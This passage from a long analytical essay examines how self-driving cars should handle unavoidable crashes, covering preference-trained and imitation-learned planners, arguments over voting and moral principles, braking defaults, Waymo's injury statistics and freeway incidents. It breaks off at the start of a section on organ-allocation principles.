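Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used pairwise choices to train driving software. The software takes over when braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. Two raters with no training in ethics looked at pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethical one. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a reward for reinforcement learning.

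The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and tested the software against two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that injured the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, so the software only had to learn to give the same answer every time. Mbrice and colleagues treat that part as a check that the training worked. The stay-on-course rule also oversimplifies Kant. It would require Foot's tram driver, for example, to run over the five.

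After training on the raters' choices, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the software directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the software had learned these preferences accurately.

Part of the result points to a simpler explanation. The software swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of the scenarios. It is hard to think of a moral view that permits one and forbids the other. The learned reward also stopped tracking real outcomes partway through training, which often happens when a model overfits a small dataset. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to support claims about people in general. Still, the experiment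 shows that a designer who wants a car to minimise casualties should not assume that human feedback will produce one.

The US defence research agency DARPA began its In the Moment programme in 2022 on the premise that experts will disagree. The programme concerns battlefield triage, where experienced medics may rank the same casualties differently and no answer is known to be right. It aims to build algorithms that match the priorities of a particular trusted decision-maker, and to find out whether people would then be willing to let the algorithms decide. This makes sense for a commander who would have delegated to that medic anyway. It is harder to justify on a public road, because neither the children nor the worker has chosen anybody to decide for them.

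### Whether a vote can make a rule right

Noothigattu and colleagues defend aggregating people's judgments on the grounds that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing, and a car still has to act. When experts disagree, giving everyone a say seems fairer than letting a manufacturer choose a theory. They would use the vote only when no technical solution exists and the law does not settle the matter. They also hope that individual mistakes will cancel out in a large group.

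Averaging many people's judgments does not remove the mistakes they share. Majorities have supported slavery and denied women the vote, and a machine that averaged their opinions would have reproduced those views. Users of the Moral Machine favoured people of high status, and adding more users like them would not remove that preference. Even a majority that is right does not automatically have authority over other people. Democratic laws are legitimate partly because of constitutional rights, open debate and courts that can overrule a parliament, and an online poll has none of these. On this view, a car should follow legitimate public law instead of poll results.

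This objection is convincing about age and status, but it gives a manufacturer no guidance where the law is unclear, as it is in version 2. Putting the law first and the vote second, as Noothigattu and colleagues suggest, partly answers the objection, but minorities remain exposed wherever the law does not protect them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes two people who both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other passengers. If two-thirds of voters were like the first and both groups felt equally strongly, the average would send the car towards the pedestrians whenever the numbers were equal, and the other third would never get their way.

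*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* explores one remedy, a voting rule that gives each group a share of influence over a long series of decisions. A car following such a rule could protect pedestrians in some crashes and passengers in otherwise identical ones, much as in Saunders's weighted lottery.

### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) generalize Grunwald's objection to the Moral Machine in *Taking Principles Seriously*. They argue that people's approval of an action does not by itself imply that a machine ought to do it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. Learning from better people would not solve the problem, because designers need a moral standard to decide who counts as better. Learning from ethicists would not solve it either, because irrelevant details have turned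 out to sway their judgments of cases about as easily as other people's.

Defenders of voting can reply that they also rely on a moral premise, that everyone at risk should have an equal say when experts disagree, so their argument does not derive a duty from facts alone. Kim and colleagues accept that a premise can bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", but point out that somebody then has to justify the premise. They are right, but their own principles need justifying too, and they outline these without fully defending them. The is-ought gap therefore does not favour either side, and the dispute is about which moral premise is better supported.

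Their alternative is to take the principles from moral theory and use data only to establish facts. One principle is that an action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did it. Suppose an ambulance's software always turns on the siren so that the ambulance arrives sooner. If every ambulance did so on every trip, drivers might start to ignore sirens. Researchers can survey drivers to predict whether this would happen, and if it would, the software's rule violates the principle.

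A second principle forbids actions that the agent must believe will interfere with somebody else's legitimate plans, for example by seriously injuring that person. A third requires the agent to choose the action with the greatest total benefit from those the other two allow. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another vehicle close behind it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because the car will certainly hit the pedestrian otherwise, whereas braking might not cause a crash behind, even if one is likely.

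This test rules out neither choice in the bus example, because the car might miss the bus if it brakes and might miss the worker if it swerves. The decision then depends on total benefit, so the car brakes in version 1 and swerves in version 2. But the second principle would forbid the swerve if the car were certain to hit the worker, and would not forbid it if the chance were 99%. One percentage point hardly seems important enough to decide whether his claim not to be hit can be outweighed, and a car's sensors could not reliably measure the difference.

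## Learning by imitating human drivers

Designers can also use imitation learning, which means training the car to reproduce recorded human driving. This requires no surveys or moral theory, and nobody has to state an exchange rate between harms, because whatever rates human drivers apply should show in how they drive.

### Copying what drivers do

The simplest method copies actions directly. Each moment of a recording pairs what the car's sensors detected with what the driver did. A neural network predicts the driver's action at each moment, and training adjusts the network to make this error as small as possible:

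error = sum over all recorded moments of (network's action − driver's action)²

Suppose three drivers pass a cyclist at distances of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 metres. The network learns to leave the average gap, 1.5 metres, because that gives the smallest total error. That gap sets a level of risk for cyclists that nobody chose.

Averaging what drivers do can also be dangerous. If half the drivers steer left around a fallen branch and half steer right, a car that steers by the average will drive into it. Engineers can avoid this by having the network estimate how likely each manoeuvre is. But if 60% of drivers in some emergency braked and 40% swerved, those percentages would not be a reason for the car to do either.

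### Working out what drivers want

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the cost function that would make the recorded driving sensible. Suppose the designers assume that drivers care about delay and about hitting someone:

cost of a path = seconds of delay + b × probability of a collision

Training then looks for a value of b for which no alternative path has a lower cost than the one the driver took. If a driver waits 10 seconds behind a cyclist to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of a collision, b must be at least 1 million. If the same driver later overtakes at the same risk to avoid a 60-second wait, b can be at most 6 million. This driver therefore treats a collision as equivalent to a delay of 12 to 69 days.

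A car can apply a cost function, unlike a copied action, to situations that are missing from the driving data, and people can look at b and object to it. But the method assumes that drivers know the risks. A driver who underestimates the danger of overtaking cyclists looks the same in the data as one who cares little about them.

### Which cars learn this way

Companies disclose little about how much their cars rely on imitation. A Waymo job advertisement lists "learning from demonstration" among its AI team's subjects, alongside reinforcement learning. Waymo also uses "critic" models that grade driving, pick out problem cases from its logs and supply signals for training. Grading requires some standard of good driving, so training with these models involves more than copying human drivers.

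The London company Wayve has attracted $2.8 billion in investment, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Wayve (2026) describes its technology as end-to-end AI, which engineers usually start training on recorded human driving. Its cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars still need a human driver because they are licensed as private hire vehicles.

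In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive warned that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best AI models make things up and a car on the road cannot try again. Waymo competes with these companies, but the worry is reasonable for rare emergencies because the network has few examples of them to learn from.

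### Why the recordings contain no rule for the bus

Near-fatal choices, such as one between a school bus and a road worker, are almost absent from driving data. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that even ordinary collision avoidance is often under-represented, which makes it hard to learn from data alone.

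Small errors also add up. Recorded drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so the network sees few examples of how to recover from the lane's edge. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the car into a situation that isn't in the recordings. The chance that this hasn't happened after a minute is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. Engineers can let the network practise recovering in simulation, but it has no driver to copy there, so they have to write rewards for it. This brings back the exchange rates that imitation was supposed to avoid.

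Even a perfect recording of the bus example would not reveal a rule. Suppose a human driver, alone in the car, faces version 2 and swerves. The table shows how bad each option is under four sets of values.

| What the driver cares about | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Only the driver's own safety | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Everyone except the worker | 0.63 | 0.02 |
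| Everyone, with each child counting three times | 1.71 | 0.42 |

Swerving is the better choice under all four, so the recording fits each of them. It would also fit a driver who never saw the worker. In version 1, a driver who cared about everyone equally would brake, while a selfish one would still swerve, but hardly any driver will ever face both versions.

Everyday choices are ambiguous in the same way. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) scored four possible paths for a car behind a slow cyclist, giving different weights to the interests of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker who wants cars to obey the law. Most of the possible weightings fell into a few large regions, and within each region the same path scored best. Seeing which path a car takes therefore narrows its weights only to a region.

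### What drivers do in an emergency

Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, tested 64 drivers in a simulator in Leeds. After about 13 minutes of normal driving at 40 mph, an oncoming car began to cross into the driver's lane and would hit them about five seconds later if they did nothing. Each driver faced one of three versions, and only once, so that nobody could learn to expect it.

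| Path of the oncoming car | Drivers | Avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Right across the lane, leaving a gap towards the centre of the road | 21 | 19 |
| Partly into the lane, leaving a gap at the edge of the road | 21 | 20 |
| Into the middle of the lane, straight at the driver | 22 | 3 |

Drivers reliably found a clear way out when there was one. In the third group, some braked first, some steered towards the centre and some towards the edge, and many changed direction partway through. The three who escaped all steered towards the centre without braking, and two of them then ran off the road.

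Johnson and colleagues warn against judging these manoeuvres by their results. If the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane, the three who escaped would probably have crashed, and several of the others would have escaped. A network trained only on successful escapes would therefore learn partly from manoeuvres that worked by luck.

Johnson and colleagues call only a driver's first reaction a reflex, and it was usually to lift a foot off the accelerator. Drivers typically steered and braked 3.5 to 4 seconds after the other car started to move across, and which way they steered depended on where the gap was. Drivers respond faster to sudden dangers. In a 1991 simulator experiment that Johnson and colleagues review, a car pulled out at a junction, and drivers took about 0.8 seconds to steer and 1 second to brake, but four-fifths of them still hit it. A driver with only half a second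 would usually not have time to start steering or braking, let alone to compare the possible victims.

These drivers knew they were in no real danger, and the Leeds simulator was fairly basic. Evidence from real crashes is inconsistent. According to Johnson and colleagues, one analysis found that 32% of drivers had tried to avoid the crash, while another found that all of them had.

### A model of the driver

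Schumann and colleagues, who work at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, built a computer model to explain how drivers behave in emergencies. It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which people act to bring about what they expect and prefer to observe. The simulated driver repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the other vehicle's position and speed from how large it looks and how quickly it grows.
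2. Predict where it might go, assuming at first that it will obey the rules of the road.
3. Keep to the current plan until enough evidence builds up against it.
4. Compare a limited number of new plans and take the best.

A plan scores better if it maintains speed, stays in the lane, avoids harsh braking and steering, keeps a safe distance, and avoids a collision or at least reduces the impact speed. This scoring amounts to a cost function, which the researchers adjusted by hand until the model behaved like real drivers.

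They used two sets of human data for this, one from earlier research on how people brake when the car in front stops suddenly and the other from the Leeds experiment. They then tested the model, without further adjustment, against a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned into the path of each of 52 drivers. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the drivers'.

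When the car ahead braked, the simulated driver mostly braked at low speeds and swerved at high speeds, often while braking. At 15 metres per second, it was more likely to brake without swerving if the gap was longer. These results fit the general pattern in earlier research, but there is too little human data to check the details. When the oncoming car headed straight for it, the simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs, compared with 86% of the people in Leeds.

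The model also helps show which human limits a machine would inherit by copying drivers. Letting the simulated driver compare ten times as many plans cut its crash rate in that case from 82% to 52%. When the researchers removed the assumption that other drivers obey the rules, the simulated driver avoided nearly every collision in the more dangerous version of the junction test. A faithful copy would compare as few plans as a human does, assume that other drivers obey the rules, and reproduce the 0.2-second delay of moving a foot between pedals.

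The cost function does not depend on who is in the way or how many people might be hurt. In the bus example, if the impact speeds were similar and the penalty for leaving the lane was small, a planner using this function would swerve in both versions, like any car that only minimises the probability of a collision. Each test involved only one other vehicle, so the results do not show that drivers are indifferent to whom they hit. But the model could explain their behaviour without any rule for trading some lives against others, so a car could not learn such a rule from these experiments.

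### Leben's case against copying

Engineers could keep human drivers' preferences while removing their slow reactions and limited planning. Derek Leben, the philosopher who proposed the maximin rule for cars, thinks those preferences are also a poor guide. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), he argues that engineers should solve the problem that human moral psychology evolved to solve, rather than simulate that psychology.

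Like Kim and colleagues, Leben objects that a machine copying people also copies their biases, and that choosing better examples requires a moral theory. He thinks that moral instincts evolved because they helped self-interested creatures cooperate. At a crowded junction, for example, each driver may gain by edging forward, but if they all do it, nobody gets through. Leben holds that some rules solve such cooperation problems objectively better than others, and that finding them is an engineering task like building a bridge. In his view, older traditions can supply ideas for these rules but don't determine which ones work.

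The physicist Sean Carroll questioned this in a podcast interview, *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*. Leben said that he gives moral intuitions almost no weight as evidence. He accepted that maximin would have a car break one leg of each of 50 pedestrians rather than both legs of its passenger, although he found that result crazy. Carroll suggested that such a result may mean the theory is wrong. That seems right, since a theory about how people can live together should be one they could bring themselves to accept. But Leben's objection to copying human drivers does not depend on maximin.

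A strong reply to Leben is that human drivers have social knowledge that isn't in any rulebook. Drivers rely on one another to behave normally, and Schumann and colleagues found that without this assumption their simulated driver became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. Drivers also signal by flashing their lights or moving over slightly. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a driver who steers early towards the edge of the road may be signalling to an oncoming driver to return to their own lane. Many of these norms vary between cultures, and an engineer working from first principles would probably miss most of them.

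This is a good reason to learn from drivers how to predict and signal, but not who should bear a risk. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the gap drivers leave beside a cyclist is partly a courtesy the cyclist expects and also affects how much danger the cyclist is in.

### Checking the plan against human reasons

A middle course is to add a separate check on people's reasons to any planner, whether engineers wrote it or it learned from data. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, a proposal from Delft, tests its check with a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. Three scores start at 1 and can fall towards 0:

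- The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses into the oncoming lane.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver's score falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

The limits draw on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave, so the method does learn from people, but what it takes from them is explicit. If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new plan and may temporarily reduce the penalty for entering the oncoming lane.

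In simulation, the car without the check stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the check, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook and arrived after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped while it was overtaking, and all three then returned to 1.

The check detects that a plan neglects somebody, but does not determine whose reasons should prevail. In the simulation, a driver's impatience was enough to make the car break a traffic rule. The companion study by Suryana and colleagues adds weights to compare alternative paths. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest, which is surprising for a method meant to take cyclists' comfort seriously. Suryana and colleagues also multiply each score by a factor intended to prevent the weights from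 neglecting anyone. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it scales every path's score equally and cannot change which path wins, except when someone's weight is zero, which makes all the scores zero.

In the bus example, both braking and swerving would probably push somebody's score below any sensible limit, so the check would trigger a search for a new plan when no better one existed. The check could do more good a few seconds earlier, if it made the car slow down while there was still room to stop.

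## Evidence from real roads and driverless cars in service

A car that slows down early enough may never have to choose between the bus and the worker. Some philosophers and many people in the industry think such choices rarely arise on real roads, or that hard braking resolves them when they do. If they are right, the rules compared so far matter less than the quality of a car's sensors and brakes.

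### How traffic differs from a trolley case

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, find three differences between trolley cases and programming driverless cars for crashes. The first is that engineers, lawyers, regulators and the public can decide a car's behaviour years ahead, considering anything they think relevant. The second is that nobody knows for certain what each choice will lead to. Both are close to Roff's objections. The third is that trolley cases leave out blame and liability, which people ask about as soon as a real crash happens.

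Their main example is a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for a car with five passengers. The car can swerve onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. It cannot know the weight of the truck's load or whether the truck's driver will brake in the last half-second. It can only estimate how slippery the road is, how likely the passengers are to survive, and whether the man will jump clear. The car therefore has to choose between risks rather than between five certain deaths and one. Many people who would refuse to kill the man for certain might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five, but trolley cases don't test this because they treat the outcomes as certain.

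These differences alone do not make trolley cases useless. As *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues, a critic has to explain which difference stops a judgment about a trolley from applying to a car. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks uncertainty is not such a difference. A planner that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability still needs the values, and trolley cases help show what should affect them. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A car could brake and let the skid continue, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, so something besides harm must matter. This conclusion holds even if such a skid never happens.

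That is a good defence of using trolley cases to find out which features of an outcome matter. It helps less with version 2 of the bus example, because everyone's fate in a trolley case is certain, so there are no small risks to compare with a large one.

### Whether a car could choose and still be unable to stop

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the choice could arise. In Keeling's summary of the argument, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face such a dilemma. At high speed the crash may be unavoidable, but the car probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but replies that it would not matter, just as the ideal gas law helps predict how real gases behave even though no real gas fits its assumption that particles take up no space.

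Himmelreich's argument seems right for slow cars but weaker for fast ones. The table assumes that a car's tyres can slow or turn it at up to 8 metres per second squared, and that it must move 2 metres sideways to miss an obstacle. It also assumes a perfect driver and ignores reaction time.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.3 m | 6.8 m |
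| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 14.1 m | 10.4 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25.0 m | 14.0 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56.3 m | 21.1 m |

Below about 40 km/h, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to steer clear. At 108 km/h, it can still steer clear for 35 metres after it has become too close to stop. Real cars need more room for both, especially for steering, because they have to straighten up afterwards, but a fast car can still have some control left when it can no longer stop. These distances do not show whether somebody is standing in each of the two paths.

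### No good count exists

Nobody knows how often that happens. Crash reports record what a vehicle hit and how badly people were hurt, but not what else it could have hit, and they leave out drivers who faced two dangers and escaped both.

Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a dilemma arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. That rate is illustrative and isn't based on data.

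Driverless cars have not yet driven far enough to give a better estimate of how often dilemmas occur, so the absence of a known case is very weak evidence that dilemmas are rare. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even if its cars had met no dilemmas, the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet happened implies that the true rate could be as high as one in 90 million miles. That would mean more than 130,000 dilemmas a year worldwide.

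There is better evidence that cars meet simpler emergencies. Waymo reports that pedestrians regularly appear from behind parked cars and that other vehicles regularly run red lights. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing each driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. It could not prevent a collision in the other 18%, but this does not mean it had a choice of whom to hit.

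The best-known early crashes also had simpler causes. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes a Google car that hit a bus in 2016, a Tesla whose sensors did not distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Each car had a person who was supposed to supervise it, so none was strictly driverless. Google promised afterwards to make its software better at predicting what buses would do, and Tesla promised better detection of white trucks. A different rule for weighing lives would not have helped with either problem.

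### What companies say

People in the industry have complained that talk of trolley problems stifles innovation, because crashes that pose such dilemmas are so unlikely. Their usual answer is that the car should brake. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

Mercedes got into trouble the same year after an interviewer at the Paris motor show asked its representative Christoph von Hugo how the company would program its cars for accidents. Business Insider reported in a headline that Mercedes planned to let its cars kill pedestrians in some situations. European type-approval rules would now exclude a car that put its passengers first in this way.

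Such remarks are weak evidence of what the software does. Chatham's "almost always" also allows for exceptions, which he did not specify.

### Why straight braking sheds the most speed

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, offers a physical argument for Chatham's answer. It applies to a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking:

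1. The danger comes from the car's motion, so the car should lose as much speed as it can before the collision. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, whom Davnall cites, found that a pedestrian's risk of death is more than twice as high at 50 km/h as at 40, and more than five times as high as at 30.
2. Only the tyres can slow or turn the car. They grip best while rolling, because the patch of rubber touching the road is then momentarily still. Once a tyre slides, it grips less.
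3. There is a limit to how much force a rolling tyre can take before it slides. Braking and turning both use up this grip.
4. A car that swerves must therefore brake less hard, and hit things faster, or go over the limit and skid.
5. A skidding car may spin and take the impact on its side, where it protects people badly. In figures that Davnall takes from D. C. Richards, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3% from the front and 25% from the side.

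Braking in a straight line also makes the outcome easier to foresee. The car stays under control, and other people can predict where it is going and get out of the way. If the car swerves, a child who has run into the road may jump back onto the pavement and into its new path.

Davnall overstates one step by treating the two demands on the tyre as if they simply added up. Braking and turning forces act at right angles, so they combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do:

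√(braking² + turning²) ≤ maximum grip

A car that uses 60% of its grip to turn can still use 80% of it to brake, rather than 40%. Suppose it is travelling at 54 km/h and somebody steps out 10 metres ahead. With the same tyres as before, straight braking slows the car to 29 km/h by the time it reaches that person. If it turns with 60% of its grip, it is still travelling at 35 km/h at that point but has moved about 1.4 metres sideways. This may be just enough to miss a person, though not the back of a bus. Straight braking slows the car most, but a moderate swerve reduces braking less than Davnall implies. Davnall's argument is stronger on uncertainty, since the car may lack information about how slippery the road is or what is beside it.

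### The bus and the worker again

Davnall's firm conclusion covers only cases where neither obstacle is a vehicle on the road, so strictly it does not apply to the bus. The physics behind it still applies, but in version 1 it only strengthens the case for braking, which already has the lower total risk.

In version 2 the total risk is 0.63 if the car brakes and 0.42 if it swerves. Braking would be less risky only if the swerve were much more dangerous than estimated. For example, the chance of hitting the worker might be above 0.76 instead of 0.5, or there might be other workers whom the car cannot see. A more dangerous swerve is fairly plausible at road works, because the surface may be loose and people may be standing behind machinery.

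But a careful designer would already have included such dangers in the 0.42. If the planner estimates the risk of a skid correctly, a further rule against swerving counts that risk twice. The rule makes more sense as protection against overly optimistic estimates, which designers have good reason to suspect when the car has never practised that swerve on that road.

Davnall argues that a car cannot rely on the number of people at risk to justify a swerve, because people hide one another from its sensors and it cannot count them reliably. A school bus is easier to recognise than a crowd, but it may be empty. Suppose half the school buses on the road carry 20 children and half carry none. The expected number is then 10, but with the version 2 figures the car should swerve only for 13 or more. A car that cannot see inside the bus should therefore brake, even if its only aim is to minimise total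 risk.

### Braking as the default

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral researcher, argued in December 2025 that braking should be the default in any crash. Part of the case rests on UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep to their lane by themselves while a person stays ready to take over. It lets such a car take evasive action on three conditions:

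- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

A swerve with an even chance of hitting a road worker would seem to fail the second condition, however many children are on the bus. The regulation does not govern driverless cars, but Hölzer answers that the difference between partly and fully automated cars is largely theoretical in an emergency, because handing control to a person moments before a collision serves no purpose. Hölzer also expects the rules for partly automated cars to influence those for fully automated ones.

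Hölzer also reads the German act of 2021 as supporting the same conclusion. The act requires the car to reduce damage, and a swerve counts as doing so only if the car can predict the result well enough. Leaving the road might mean rolling over or hitting something the sensors had missed. On this reading, the car would brake in both versions unless it could predict the outcome of swerving unusually well.

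Hölzer also argues that most such dilemmas would probably begin with somebody breaking the law, and that it seems wrong to make a law-abiding person in the next lane suffer for it. This doesn't help with the bus case, because neither the children nor the worker has broken any rule. Hölzer adds that braking even fits the aim of saving the greatest number, because it avoids adding risks that nobody can control. In version 2, that is true only if those added risks are large. One advantage of the default is that the public already likes cars that stay in their lane.

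### Where braking is not enough

On a bend, a car that brakes as hard as possible may run straight on into oncoming traffic or off the road. Davnall thinks this is manageable, since cars take tight corners slowly and a driverless car can slow down further where the lane is narrow. The car would still have to use some of its grip for turning rather than braking.

An oncoming truck is a harder case, because stopping does little to soften a head-on collision with something much heavier that is still moving. Davnall points out that braking gives the truck's driver more room to correct the mistake and lets the car turn more sharply, but accepts that mounting a low kerb and then stopping may sometimes be safer. In the Leeds simulator, too, most drivers avoided an oncoming car when it left a gap to steer into.

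Braking also affects the vehicle behind. Suppose a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car that a large truck is following too closely. Braking gently would be best, but the car would have to be sure that the object was a tarpaulin. Davnall is inclined to favour hard braking as a general policy, partly because the fault for a rear-end collision lies with whoever was following too closely. Fault decides the insurance claim, but it does not determine whether the policy injures more people.

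### Injuries in Waymo's service

Records from driverless cars in service can at least show how much harm the cars do in total. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and counts every crash regardless of fault.

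| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

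The intervals in the last column are calculated from Waymo's counts and treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. The reductions are large even at the cautious end of each interval.

Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes in the United States, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Critics can reasonably question the correction, since the true share of unreported crashes probably varies from city to city. But the reduction in serious injuries is even larger, and it involves no such correction.

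Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven vehicles from recent model years. That comparison accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers, and Waymo has no mileage data for sober drivers alone. Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

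The smallest reduction in the table is relevant to the braking default. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. The figures do not show how many of these rear-end crashes involved a Waymo car that had braked hard, so they do not prove that its braking causes them. They do suggest that anyone who recommends braking in every emergency should look closely at the risk of being hit from behind.

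### Who bears the harm that remains

Total harm can fall sharply under almost any distribution of the harm that remains. Hölzer warns that a system built to minimise crashes could reduce total harm while shifting danger from people in vehicles to people outside them.

Waymo's figures show no sign of a shift that broad. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in about 13% of its injury crashes, compared with 20% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. But a narrower shift, of the kind that worries Koopman and Widen, could go unnoticed. For example, if 2 of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers would have injured road workers, and 4 of Waymo's 7 did, pedestrian crashes would still have fallen by 93% while crashes that injured road workers doubled. The numbers of road workers are invented, but the published categories don't rule them out.

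Waymo also scores each crash by its worst injury, because the federal crash reports it relies on do not give the number of people hurt at each level of severity. A collision that seriously injured one child would therefore count the same as one that seriously injured ten. This is sensible for comparing crash rates, but it hides how many people were hurt, which is what separates the rules in version 2.

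We also cannot tell from low figures for pedestrians how much weight the software gives them. A car that detects people early will hit fewer of them even if it is programmed to protect only itself. The Munich group's selfish planner also did much less harm to pedestrians than the planner that ignored risk.

### Driving into road works

In November 2026 Waymo's cars put road workers in danger in situations that involved no dilemma. Three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned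 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, according to Fortune (November 2026).

Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second such halt of the year. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, and the company had taken corrective steps, but the department found that the problem persisted.

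No choice of weights would have prevented this. If the software does not recognise that a lane is closed, it will treat it as a normal place to drive, however heavily it weights a road worker's safety. If it has not yet detected the worker either, the worker's risk enters the cost function as zero and remains zero under any weight. At freeway speed, the car may be too close to stop by the time its sensors detect a person behind the cones.

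Nyholm recounts that the novelist Dorothy Allison refused to say whom she would save when there was only one lifeboat, and asked why nobody had provided more. Engineers can ask a similar question about closed lanes and expect a useful answer. At the blog's invented rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles, Waymo's cars would have to drive 44 times the distance in the company's safety figures to meet one, whereas three of them entered the same lane closure near Burlingame.

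The safety figures could not have been used to predict this because they exclude freeways and count only crashes. They omit cases where a car drives through a work zone and happens to miss everyone.

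## Allocation of organs and emergency care by formula

Transplant services record who was waiting when an organ arrived, who received it, and what happened to the others. Waymo's safety figures lack this kind of record. Transplant services also allocate organs by written rules, so their experience shows what happens when an explicit theory is applied to real people.

### Eight principles

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sort the usual proposals into four groups and find a weakness in each.

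| Aim | Principle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Same chance for someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain four months |
| | First come, first served | Favours people with money, time and connections |
| Favour the worst off | Sickest first | Ignores how much treatment would help, and people who will be just as sick later |
| | Youngest first | Puts infants ahead of young adults |
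| Produce the most benefit | Most lives saved | Ignores how long people have lived or will live |
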